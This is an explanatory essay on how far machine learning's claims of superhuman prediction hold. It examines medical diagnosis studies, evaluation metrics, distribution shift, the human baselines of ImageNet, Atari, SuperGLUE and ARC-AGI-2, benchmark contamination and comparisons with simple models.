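# How far machine learning's claims to superhuman prediction hold in high-stakes decisions

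## What the claim of superhuman performance says, and what critics object to

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of having engineers write them. To build a program that finds tumours, engineers give it many scans labelled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The resulting model can then return an answer or a probability for a new scan. Deep learning, the technique behind most recent results, does this with many layers of simple calculations, each feeding the next. Hospitals, courts, weather services and welfare offices now use machine learning models.

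Researchers and companies often call such models superhuman. A model's performance is superhuman if it scores better than a particular human comparator on a particular task and measure, and the term means little unless all three are named. In high-stakes decisions, where an error can deprive a person of life, health, liberty or livelihood, the conditions under which the model and humans are compared matter just as much.

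### One claim and what it leaves open

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with o1-preview and o1, two of OpenAI's large language models (models that learn from vast amounts of text and answer in text). It concluded that such models had reached "superhuman performance on general medical diagnostic and management reasoning". The version published in *Science* in April 2026, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), dropped "superhuman" from the title and abstract. It reported that the model "outperformed physician baselines", though the results had hardly changed.

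In the paper's experiment with emergency patients, models and two senior physicians listed likely diagnoses from the written record at three points in each patient's stay. The paper notes that emergency doctors mostly do a different job, deciding who goes first, where each patient goes next and what to do right away. The measure was the share of patients for whom the list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it. The records came from 76 patients at one Boston hospital, and neither the physicians nor the models could see or hear the patients.

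Changing any one of these can change the result. In another of the experiments, on 20 teaching cases, graders gave o1-preview full marks for its written reasoning on 78 of 80 answers, against 28 of 80 for senior physicians. In the same experiment, the model had no significant lead over senior physicians or trainees on "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor must at least consider. The 2024 version still claimed "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, later described the finding more narrowly, telling Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that good diagnostic performance does not mean that deploying the model makes a difference to patient care.

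### Better than whom?

Headlines tend to leave out whom a system was compared with, though that choice alone can change the size of a result. In October 2026 Microsoft reported on MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system tested on 304 difficult published cases. Anews' *Microsoft ai outperforms doctors in medical diagnosis study* (2026) gives two margins. The system was about 2.3 times as accurate as doctors who could consult books and the internet, and about 3.7 times as accurate as doctors who could not. If both ratios rest on the same score for the system, then doctors with references did about 1.6 times as well as doctors without them, and a good part of the larger margin comes from the lack of references. The doctors were also generalists, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, whereas a patient with a baffling illness usually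 ends up seeing a specialist.

On a task that needs training, lay people are the easiest comparison group to beat. *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models* (Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues, 2024) recounts an earlier test of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, against 5,000 lay people with internet access and 21 practising primary care physicians. GPT-3 judged how urgently a patient needed care about as accurately as the lay people, so its performance could correctly be called human-level even though it was significantly worse than the physicians.

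The word "expert" is similarly ambiguous, because experts differ in skill. Suppose five radiologists read the same 100 scans and get 60, 65, 70, 75 and 90 of them right, an average of 72. A model that gets 76 right beats the average and four of the five radiologists, but a patient would still do better with the fifth.

A panel of doctors is even harder to beat. If three doctors are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. A model that is right 75% of the time would be more accurate than each doctor but less accurate than the vote. Real doctors tend to get the same hard cases wrong, so voting usually helps less than this, but it often helps some, and comparing a model with single doctors leaves out that gain.

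Machine learning models can also be compared with simple formulas and physics models. A simple formula is a useful comparator where people predict badly. If judges can hardly tell which defendants will offend again, a formula that uses only age and past convictions might beat them too, and in that case a large model's win over the judges would be no reason to buy it. A physics model, which computes what will happen from known equations, is the comparator that matters most in weather forecasting, since no human forecaster works out the temperature over a whole continent by hand. A model can beat the best expert and still lose to a simple formula, so a win over one comparator doesn't necessarily imply a win over another.

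### What the scores measure

Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a disease that 50 of them have. One model clears everybody. Its accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct, is 95%, but it is useless because it finds none of the sick people. A second model flags 45 of the 50 sick people and mistakenly flags 95 of the 950 healthy ones. Its accuracy is only 90%, even though it finds most of the people who have the disease.

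Sensitivity and specificity distinguish the models properly. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches, which is zero for the first model and 90% (45 out of 50) for the second. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, which is 100% for the first model and 90% (855 out of 950) for the second. Even the second model's results need careful handling, because only 45 of the 140 people it flags, about a third, are ill. The share is this low because healthy people far outnumber sick people.

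Most models give each person a score, and somebody then picks the threshold above which a person is flagged. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures performance without depending on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three sick patients get scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two healthy patients get 0.5 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The model ranks five of them correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

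Some headlines have exaggerated a model's performance by confusing AUC with accuracy. In *The Media's Coverage of AI is Bogus*, published in Scientific American, former computer science professor Eric Siegel criticizes a well-known case. A 2018 Stanford University study claimed 91% accuracy at telling gay men from straight men by their photographs. The 91% was an AUC, which meant that, given one gay man and one straight man, the model could pick out the gay man 91% of the time. In practice, the model would not be given such pairs, and the study estimated that only about 7% of men are gay. Siegel points out that if the model were set to find two thirds of gay men, more than half of the men it flagged would be straight.

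AUC also measures only how well a model ranks cases. A model that gives 0.2 to everyone who is ill and 0.1 to everyone who is well has a perfect AUC, but a doctor who read its 0.2 as a 20% risk would send sick people home. This model lacks calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

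The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25, which is a useful baseline.

Squaring the error discourages exaggeration. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who gives 0.8 receives an average penalty of 0.16 (0.04 four times out of five and 0.64 the fifth time). A forecaster who rounds up to certainty receives no penalty four times out of five and a penalty of 1 the fifth time, for an average of 0.20.

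### Cases the model has not met

All of these scores describe cases already collected, which don't include future patients. Generalisation is how well a model does on cases it was not trained on, including cases from other places, times or populations. Developers usually check it by setting aside a random part of their data, training the model on the rest and scoring it on that part. This test detects models that have merely memorised their training examples.

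It catches little else, because the held-back cases come from the same hospitals, machines and years as the training cases. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, warn that a random split of a large dataset does not ensure that the test covers the situations a system will face. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. A new brand of scanner, an older population or a new virus can cause one, and the model's score then changes even though the model has not.

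The change can also make a system look better than it is. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies faces as male or female and is less accurate on darker skin. Testing it only on light-skinned faces sharply raises its accuracy, although its ability has not changed.

Models commonly fail because they rely on shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the test data but have no dependable link to it elsewhere. Burnell and colleagues describe an image classifier that was excellent at sorting pictures into categories such as "ship" and "horse", but relied on the backgrounds and on watermarks naming the source of the picture. Its high score is valid on a random split, since the held-back pictures contain the watermarks too, but it would perform poorly on pictures from other sources.

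### The case for the models

Proponents still have a reasonable case, because models can learn from far more examples than any person will see. A model can train on scans from many hospitals, for instance, which is more than a radiologist sees in a career. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020), a critical paper, also accepts that data matters. It notes that many of the algorithms date from the 1980s and attributes part of the improvement since then to the supply of examples from everyday life.

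Software does not tire, either, so it reads the last scan of a night shift just as it read the first. People also disagree with each other, even when rested. Brodeur and colleagues used five primary care cases on which 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had estimated the chance of a disease before and after a test result. The clinicians' estimates varied far more than the models' did, which means that the estimate a patient gets depends on who is on duty.

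Consistency has a drawback that its advocates mention less often. Different doctors make different mistakes, so a second opinion catches some of them. A model with a flaw repeats it for every patient in every hospital that uses it, and running the same model again is unlikely to catch the mistake.

Claims of superhuman performance also include finding patterns that people miss. The famous example is a move by AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Campolo and Crawford quote the reporter who wrote that no human would ever have made it. DeepMind's researchers called the performance of a later version "superhuman", and the word is hard to fault for Go, because the rules define the task, winning is the measure, and the best players are known. The Stanford face study similarly claims that faces hold more information about sexual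 orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret. That task has no such rules, and the result depends heavily on how the researchers chose the faces and the people they compared the model with.

Proponents are also right to compare these tools with the care people get without them. Brodeur and colleagues argue that greater use of the tools might reduce the harm from doctors' errors, delays and lack of access to care. A model could help someone who has no access to a specialist even if it doesn't outperform specialists. Predictions can also be useful without being right about every individual. Although Siegel is scornful of the headlines, he thinks that predicting somewhat better than chance improves many business and health care processes, and that models recognise some diseases in medical images very well.

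### Magic that is always right

Campolo and Crawford criticize a way of talking about deep learning that they call "enchanted determinism". It presents the technique as magical and outside present scientific knowledge, yet able to detect patterns that give unprecedented access to people's identities, emotions and character. They take the vocabulary from the sociologist Max Weber, who described modern life as disenchanted because people had come to believe that calculation could in principle master everything and that no mysterious forces remained. Deep learning consists entirely of calculation, but the people who build it cannot fully explain why it works as well as it does. Some of them describe it as magic, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called it "still a kind of magic" in an interview that Campolo and Crawford quote.

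Campolo and Crawford argue that claiming a system is highly accurate and claiming that nobody understands it support each other in practice, even though people might be expected to distrust a system nobody understands. Its accuracy justifies using it on people in hospitals and courts, and when it does harm, the lack of understanding serves as an excuse, which they sum up as "how could we have known?" In their view, the makers gain power over how institutions classify people and escape responsibility for the results.

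Campolo and Crawford's main example is the Stanford face study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski. Wang and Kosinski took photographs from a dating site, had online workers clean up the data, used an existing neural network to turn each face into 4,096 numbers, and fitted a standard statistical model to predict the sexual orientation each person had declared on the site. Campolo and Crawford give the model's score as 81% for men and 71% for women (the 91% in Siegel's article is another figure from the same study). Human judges, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, scored 61% and 54%. Campolo and Crawford object that outperforming one group of these workers reveals very little about human abilities in general. The study covered only white faces and allowed for only two sexes and two orientations. Wang and Kosinski could not explain what the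 model had picked up, so they called the result consistent with a disputed theory about prenatal hormones. Accuracy figures also cannot settle whether anyone should guess strangers' sexuality from photographs.

The criticism of this study is sound, but there is less evidence for the broader thesis that such talk shields makers from responsibility. Campolo and Crawford draw on quotations from researchers and journalists and on a few published studies. These sources show that people talk this way, but they don't document a company escaping a lawsuit, or a regulator deciding not to act, because of it. In legal scholarship, Thomasen and Kellen's *Smoke &amp; Mirrors* (2025) treats appeals to magic as a strategy for avoiding legal or moral responsibility. Lupetti and Murray-Rust, in *(Un)making AI Magic* (2024), collect examples from marketing, including a directory of AI tools that promises visitors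 they can "become superhuman". They argue that such language leads people to trust systems more or less than they should, but their own material is 52 student design projects, and they rely on other people's work for the effect on trust. These arguments are plausible, but none of these researchers has measured how much difference the language makes.

### Does it work at all?

Campolo and Crawford mostly grant that the systems succeed, at least by the narrow engineering criteria their makers choose. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, think that critics grant this much too easily. Their paper opens with the sentence "Deployed AI systems often do not work." They were surprised by how many ethicists, lawyers and policymakers share promoters' assumption that the products work, and repeat stories of superhuman ability in order to warn against it. They call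 this habit "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that feeds on the hype it attacks. One of their examples is the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which many people feared for its power to manipulate voters. Its product turned out to be barely better than chance at giving people the right personality scores.

Assuming that these systems work distorts the remedies. Work on fairness often asks how much accuracy a system must give up to treat groups equally, which presumes that the system is accurate to begin with. A right to an explanation, if its purpose is to help people do better next time, helps only when the model works. A government can weigh a product's benefits against its costs only if the product works, and a product that doesn't work should not be on the market.

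For evidence Raji and colleagues went to a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies that journalism professionals had helped to compile, and kept the 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology itself had caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four groups:

- impossible tasks, such as reading criminality from a face;
- engineering failures in design, in implementation or in missing safety features;
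- failures after deployment, when conditions change, someone attacks the system or people use it in unexpected ways;
- failures of communication, where the seller overstated or misrepresented what the system could do.

The harms are real. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud, and one of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy before the state cleared him two years later. But a collection of failures shows only that systems fail in many ways, not how often, because it leaves out the total number of systems in use. The cases also predate language models like those that Brodeur and colleagues tested, so "often do not work" is a useful warning about what to check first but a poor estimate of how likely a system built in 2026 is to fail.

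Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, extend the same complaint from products to research papers. Machine learning papers promise social benefits and support the promise with a benchmark score, which measures performance on a fixed set of test items with agreed answers. Even in conference tracks meant for applications, they write, papers still tend to rely on benchmarks alone. When the promised benefit never arrives, they argue, nobody holds the researchers to account. Their argument concerns what researchers owe the public, and they leave it to later work to trace links between particular claims and particular harms.

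Burnell and colleagues raise the most practical objection, that averages hide the failures that matter, and they want results reported case by case. They cite a face classifier that was 90% accurate overall but misclassified 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. They also cite a breast cancer system that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found, and its developers could not readily explain why. A hospital that knew only the overall score might replace its radiologists, but if it had seen the individual cases, it would be more likely to use both the system and its radiologists.

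Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full. They ask researchers to break down scores by any feature likely to affect performance, to design tests that deliberately vary those features, and to publish the result for every test item along with information about the item. They acknowledge that labelling each case takes labour, that medical privacy sometimes forbids publication, and that anyone who divides a dataset into enough subgroups will find poor results in some of them by chance. Still, outsiders could use the published results to check a claim of superhuman performance, which they can't do by arguing about vocabulary.

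Critics make two separate complaints. The first is that the wording misleads, and on this they are largely right. Siegel caught researchers calling the result of a test on pairs "accuracy", and the study by Brodeur and colleagues dropped the word "superhuman" from its title although its numbers barely changed. The second is that the models fail to generalise, so that a score earned on stored cases does not hold at the next hospital or in next year's weather. Analysing the wording cannot establish this, because a model may fail or do well at the next hospital however its makers describe it. Somebody has to try the model on new cases and count the errors, and the count may be very different for X-rays than for elections.

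## Benchmark scores set against human scores

The easiest way to count a model's errors is to test it on a benchmark. The benchmark's makers collect test items, such as photographs or pairs of sentences, and usually have people label them. Where the labels differ, the most common answer often becomes the official one. The makers then have some people take the test and use their score as the human baseline. Research teams submit their models to a public ranking, and once a model scores above the baseline, people can claim that machines do the task better than humans.

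A claim that a model outscores humans depends on the human score as much as on the model's. Research teams spend years improving their models, but the human score can come from a few people who answered a hundred questions.

### ImageNet: one annotator and 1,500 photographs

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In the contest that made it famous, a program could name five categories for each photograph and made an error only if the right one was not among them. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* appeared in February 2015 with the subtitle "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification".

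The human level, an error rate of 5.1%, came from one person. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which describes the contest, this annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, with 13 sample pictures of each category for reference. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images, mislabelled 12.0% of 258. On a sample of 204 images, the paper puts the error of an "optimistic" human annotator at 2.4%.

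Whether a model counts as superhuman depends on which of these human scores it is compared with. GoogLeNet, a leading network of 2014, got 6.7% wrong on the full test set of 100,000 images. That was worse than the annotator with more practice, but GoogLeNet would already have counted as superhuman if the contest paper had reported only the less practiced annotator. The human score also depends on which images were sampled. The more practiced annotator's error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 images is about 77 mistakes, and another random 1,500 could easily have moved the rate by a percentage point in either direction. A model that beat 5.1% by less than a point may therefore not be more accurate than even this one annotator.

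Vision researchers still report ImageNet accuracy more than any other figure, now usually as the share of images on which a model's single best guess matches the label. The labels have become the main problem. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators check the validation images, on which researchers normally report results. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed no object from any category. One photograph labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labeled as a Saharan horned viper, shows a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to non-experts. The team identified the snake by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

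With the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for conventionally trained models and by 5–6% for large language models that accept images. The old labels had counted some of the language models' correct answers as wrong. Some of the gain comes from more lenient scoring, which accepts any correct label when an image has several, and Volkov and colleagues warn against comparing the new scores directly with the old ones.

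Making a benchmark harder doesn't remove its labeling errors. Researchers often build hard benchmarks by keeping the images that existing models get wrong, which collects mislabeled images as well as difficult ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images, have a wrong label. For part of the set, that estimate again relies on one annotator.

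### Atari: beginners and record holders

Atari games became a standard test for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions raise its score. Since points in one game mean nothing in another, researchers convert them to a common scale:

normalised score = (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A program that presses buttons at random scores 0%, and one that matches the human baseline scores 100%. On this scale Rainbow, a leading program of its time, had a median score of about 200% across the games, which appears to make it twice as good as a person.

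The human player used as the baseline for Atari scores was roughly a beginner. Scores are normalised so that random play is 0% and the baseline player is 100%. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put the human world records on this scale and got a median of about 4,400%. Suppose random play in some game earns 100 points, the baseline player earns 1,100, and the record holder earns 44,100, which is 4,400%. A program with 2,100 points then has a normalised score of 200%, but its score falls to 2,000/44,000, or 4.5%, if the record holder is used as the baseline instead.

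Measured against the human records in 58 games, Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained it under stricter rules. The game console sometimes repeated the program's last action at random, which stops a program from succeeding with a memorised sequence of moves, and the program no longer got a signal in training when it lost a life. Rainbow's median dropped to 2.6%. Most earlier tests had also stopped play after 30 minutes, although people set their records over several hours. Without the time limit, Rainbow's median was 2.8%, and it beat three records.

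Programs have improved since 2019. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the beginner baseline on all 57 games of the usual set, although that baseline can be very low compared with the world records. A world record is also an extreme comparison, because it is the best result anyone has ever submitted, and a program could beat nearly every living player without reaching it.

### SuperGLUE: the audit of the human scores

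SuperGLUE is a set of ten English language tasks. In one, a model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it, and in another it decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. By 2023 the human baseline ranked eighth overall, and the best systems beat people on six of the ten tasks. Most of these systems had been trained specifically for the tasks. ChatGPT, which had not, did much worse at the time. SuperGLUE is of little use for judging newer models because the best scores had already reached 98% or 99% on several tasks, leaving almost no room for improvement.

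Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, audited how the makers of the natural language understanding (NLU) benchmarks had obtained the human scores. Their most glaring finding was that on seven of the ten tasks, people answered only a sample of the items, while the systems answered all of them. The table gives the figures for eight tasks and leaves out two small diagnostic sets. The last column is the best score among the five leading systems.

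| Task | Test items | Items people answered | Human score | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 3,245 | 100 (3%) | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| CB (is the speaker committed to a claim?) | 250 | 100 (40%) | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 500 | 100 (20%) | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC (questions on a paragraph) | 166 | 166 (100%) | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD (reading with common sense) | 10,000 | 10,000 (100%) | 91.7 | 96.4 |
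| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3,000 | 500 (17%) | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC (same word, same meaning?) | 1,400 | 300 (21%) | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 146 | 146 (100%) | 100.0 | 98.6 |

On BoolQ, human answers matched the official ones on 89 of 100 questions. With so few questions, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the best system's 3.4-point lead could be due to which questions people were given. This objection does not apply to the largest leads, on MultiRC and ReCoRD, because people answered every item there.

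For ReCoRD and MultiRC, low pay is the more relevant complaint. ReCoRD's makers hired 2,257 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them an average of $3.60 an hour, while SuperGLUE's makers paid $23.75 an hour for the tasks they tested themselves. Nobody has published the pay rate for MultiRC, where people got 18% of simple true-or-false judgements wrong. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay produced careless work. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, for instance by paying a second group more to answer the same questions.

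The rules for scoring people also differed between tasks. On most tasks, several people answered each question and their majority answer counted, so the human score is that of a small panel. On WiC, the makers averaged individual people's scores, which gives a typical person's score and is usually lower. For SQuAD1.1, a separate reading test that the audit also covers, the makers treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the other workers' answers as the correct ones. A worker whose answer matched none of the others lost the point, even if that answer was right. The best system scored 8.3 points higher than people on this test.

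Some official answers are wrong. In BoolQ, the official answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is yes, even though the accompanying passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. In a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, the answer key lists "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful reader loses points on such items, but a system can still gain them because it may have learned the labellers' habits from thousands of training examples made in the same way.

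To see how much people disagree about WiC, the auditors put six of its items to 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen. On three of the six, most participants voted against the official answer. For example, 17 of the 24 who voted thought that "fall" means different things in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but the official answer is that the meaning is the same. Six items are too few to show how common the problem is. An earlier study of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, provides better evidence. When it kept only the items on which five people all agreed, the gap between people and systems widened by more than three points on average, and on some tasks the systems' scores fell.

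Nearly all of these faults lower the human score or raise the systems' scores, so the margins in the ranking are probably too large, though by how much is unknown. Declerck and colleagues say they have not shown that humans are better either, because nobody had run the comparison properly. A proper comparison would involve training people, paying them decently, testing them on the same items as the systems, and publishing every individual answer.

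### When nobody knows the right answers

Wrong labels also make it hard to recognise a model that is better than people. If the official answers come from people, a model loses points for correcting their mistakes. Volkov and colleagues describe a case study in which annotators re-examined difficult ImageNet images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them and accepted the model's answer, in whole or in part, about half the time.

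Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, showed how to compare a model with people without knowing any of the true answers. Their method uses the fact that people who are usually right must usually agree.

If two annotators are each right with probability *p*, and their successes are independent, both are right on a fraction *p*² of the items and so agree on those. They may also agree on some wrong answers, so their agreement rate is at least *p*². This means *p* is at most the square root of the agreement rate. For example, if they agree on 81% of items, each can be right on at most 90%.

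The argument does not need full independence. It needs one annotator to be at least as likely to be right when the other is right as in general, and this usually holds because some items are easy for everybody. For *K* annotators the upper limit on their average accuracy is

U = √( sum of agreement rates over all pairs / K² )

where the pairs include each annotator with himself or herself, at an agreement of 1. With three annotators and 81% agreement between any two different people, the sum is 3 × 1 + 6 × 0.81 = 7.86. Dividing by 9 gives 0.873, and the square root is 0.935. The average annotator is therefore right on at most 93.5% of items. Leaving out the self-pairs gives a sharper estimate of 90%, but with few annotators this is only an approximation.

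Xu and colleagues use the model's ordinary benchmark score, the rate at which it agrees with the annotators' combined answer, as a lower limit on its true accuracy. This assumes that, on the items where the combined answer is wrong, the model gives the true answer more often than any particular wrong one. The correct answers that the benchmark marks as errors then outnumber the errors that it marks as correct. Under this assumption, if the model in the example agrees with the combined answer on 95% of items, it is right on at least 95% and beats the average annotator, who is right on at most 93.5%.

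Xu and colleagues applied this method to SNLI, a test of 10,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by five annotators. The average annotator could be right on at most 90.4% of pairs, and the best model scored 91.9%. On a test of whether a text is positive or negative, the limit was 96.0% and the best model scored 97.1%. They were 99.99% confident that the SNLI model beat the average annotator, but only 62% confident for the sentiment model, whose test had 1,821 items. Both confidence figures use the sharper, approximate limit and account only for chance in which items were chosen, not for the possibility that an assumption is false.

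The assumption about the model is the main concern, because models trained on human labels can learn human mistakes. Suppose the combined answer is wrong on 10% of items, and the model copies the mistake on eight out of ten of them. Suppose also that the model is right on 92% of the remaining items. Its benchmark score is then 82.8 + 8 = 90.8%, but its true accuracy is at most 84.8%, so the method would certify the model on a score at least 6 percentage points too high.

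Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two simple tasks with known answers, where people and models named the most common colour or shape in a picture, and the assumptions held. But those models trained on computer-generated pictures, so they had probably never seen a human labelling mistake. They sensibly advise anyone who uses the method to check it against true answers for a small number of items. In medicine, biopsies or later diagnoses sometimes provide these answers. Even when the assumptions hold, the method shows only that a model beats the average annotator, who may be a crowd worker.

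### ARC-AGI-2: what does 92.5% beat?

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet created the original ARC in 2019 to test reasoning from ideas that people share without special training, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Human test-takers averaged 60% on ARC-AGI-2, and every task was solved by at least two people. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%.

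The score of 92.5% is clearly higher than the average test-taker's, but lower than the test-takers' collective score, since between them they solved every task. A group can solve nearly every task without any member scoring close to 92.5%. If ten people each solve 60% of the tasks and their successes are independent, at least two of them will solve any given task more than 99% of the time. Neither human figure gives the best individual's score, which would be needed to support a claim to beat the best human solvers.

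Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied how models get their answers in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles of the same kind, and asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of the puzzles with programming tools, against 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people.

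In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Models normally receive these grids as digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the digits as quantities and proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

The comparison between o3's 27% and people's 7% is weaker than it appears. For about 19% of the grids that people got right, their rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those grids were solved with a shortcut, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, and people's rules mentioned objects and shapes far more often than the models' did, but the true gap could still be much smaller. People also saw pictures, while the models got digits. When o3 worked from pictures,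 its score fell to 29% with tools and 6% without.

Beger and colleagues then ran a small test on ARC-AGI-2 itself. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as a question mark for 1, which leaves every puzzle logically unchanged. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from about 23% to 13–17%, and on the older ARC-AGI-1 it fell from 77–81% to 63–67%. They conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the usual format, probably through training on ARC puzzles. The drop may also have occurred because models handle grids of digits more easily than grids of punctuation, which would be a milder fault. GPT-5.6 Sol is a far stronger solver than GPT-5.2, but its score of 92.5% doesn't show whether it would lose as much from the same change.

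### Leakage and contamination

A test measures how a model handles new cases only if the cases are new to it. Leakage occurs when information from the test items reaches the model during training. The form of leakage that affects language models most is contamination, in which the model's training text contains the test questions or their answers. The model can then score well from memory.

Leakage often happens by accident. Researchers who split a dataset at random may put one sentence of a document in the training set and the next in the test set. In a medical dataset, two scans of the same patient can end up on opposite sides, and a model can then get the right answer by recognising the patient rather than the disease. The audit by Declerck and colleagues cites a question-answering example in which BART, a language model, correctly answered 76% of the questions in one part of a popular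 test, but fewer than 2% of those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training.

Published scores leak information about a test even if nobody sees the answers. Suppose 100 teams submit models that are all truly 90% accurate, and the test has 1,000 items. By luck alone, the best model will score about 92%. If the other teams copy its design and try again, the field gradually adapts to that one set of items. Keeping the answers secret slows this down but does not prevent it.

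Makers of benchmarks can keep test items private, replace them regularly, and keep related documents together in either the training set or the test set. Researchers can also collect a new test set by the same method as the old one, as some did for ImageNet, and check whether models score as well on it. An outsider who has only a company's announcement can do none of this. A high score on an old public test is therefore weak evidence for a language model with undisclosed training data, however it compares with the human score.

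### The comparator that papers leave out

All of these comparisons set a complex model against people. Many papers omit an easier test, which is to compare it with a simple model. Simple formulas have long outperformed human experts. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' informal predictions with simple statistical ones in 1954, and later researchers have used short formulas to predict outcomes such as reoffending.

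*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases in which simple models matched or beat more complex ones. None of seven deep learning models outperformed simple baselines at predicting how cells respond to changes in their genes. Simpler methods could often beat six of the seven neural systems for recommending products that researchers managed to reproduce.

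To find out how widespread the problem is, the team took 36 prediction tasks from deep learning papers that had appeared since January 2024 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. For each task they asked Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, to write a program that makes the same predictions. The program could run for at most 30 minutes on ordinary processors, and it had to learn from the task's training data alone, without any pretrained model. The team repeated this five times per task and measured the result as

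simple baseline strength = (baseline's score − trivial score) / (published model's score − trivial score)

The trivial score is the score of a predictor that ignores the details of each case, such as one that always gives the most common answer. A strength of 0 means the simple baseline does no better than the trivial predictor, and a strength of 1 means it matches the published model. If the trivial predictor is right on 50% of cases, the baseline on 88% and the published model on 90%, the strength is 38/40, or 0.95.

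The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and on 12 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published model. The mean was lower, at 85.7%, because on six tasks the baselines recovered less than half of the gain. All six involved raw data such as genetic sequences or atomic positions, where deep learning might be expected to help most, although the baselines did well on some other tasks of that kind. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced nothing the team could score. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

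The team asked for a reasonable baseline, which did not have to be simple. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, a well-established method that combines many small decision rules, and 47 used PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks. These programs are cheap and quick to make, but they are not formulas that a doctor could work out on paper.

Leakage is possible here too. Claude's training data may have included the datasets or the papers, and its instructions often gave the published score as a target. Ellington and colleagues prevented Claude from accessing the test answers, but they compared its programs with the scores in the papers and did not rerun the published models under the same conditions. The 36 tasks come only from papers with public data and aren't a random sample of the literature.

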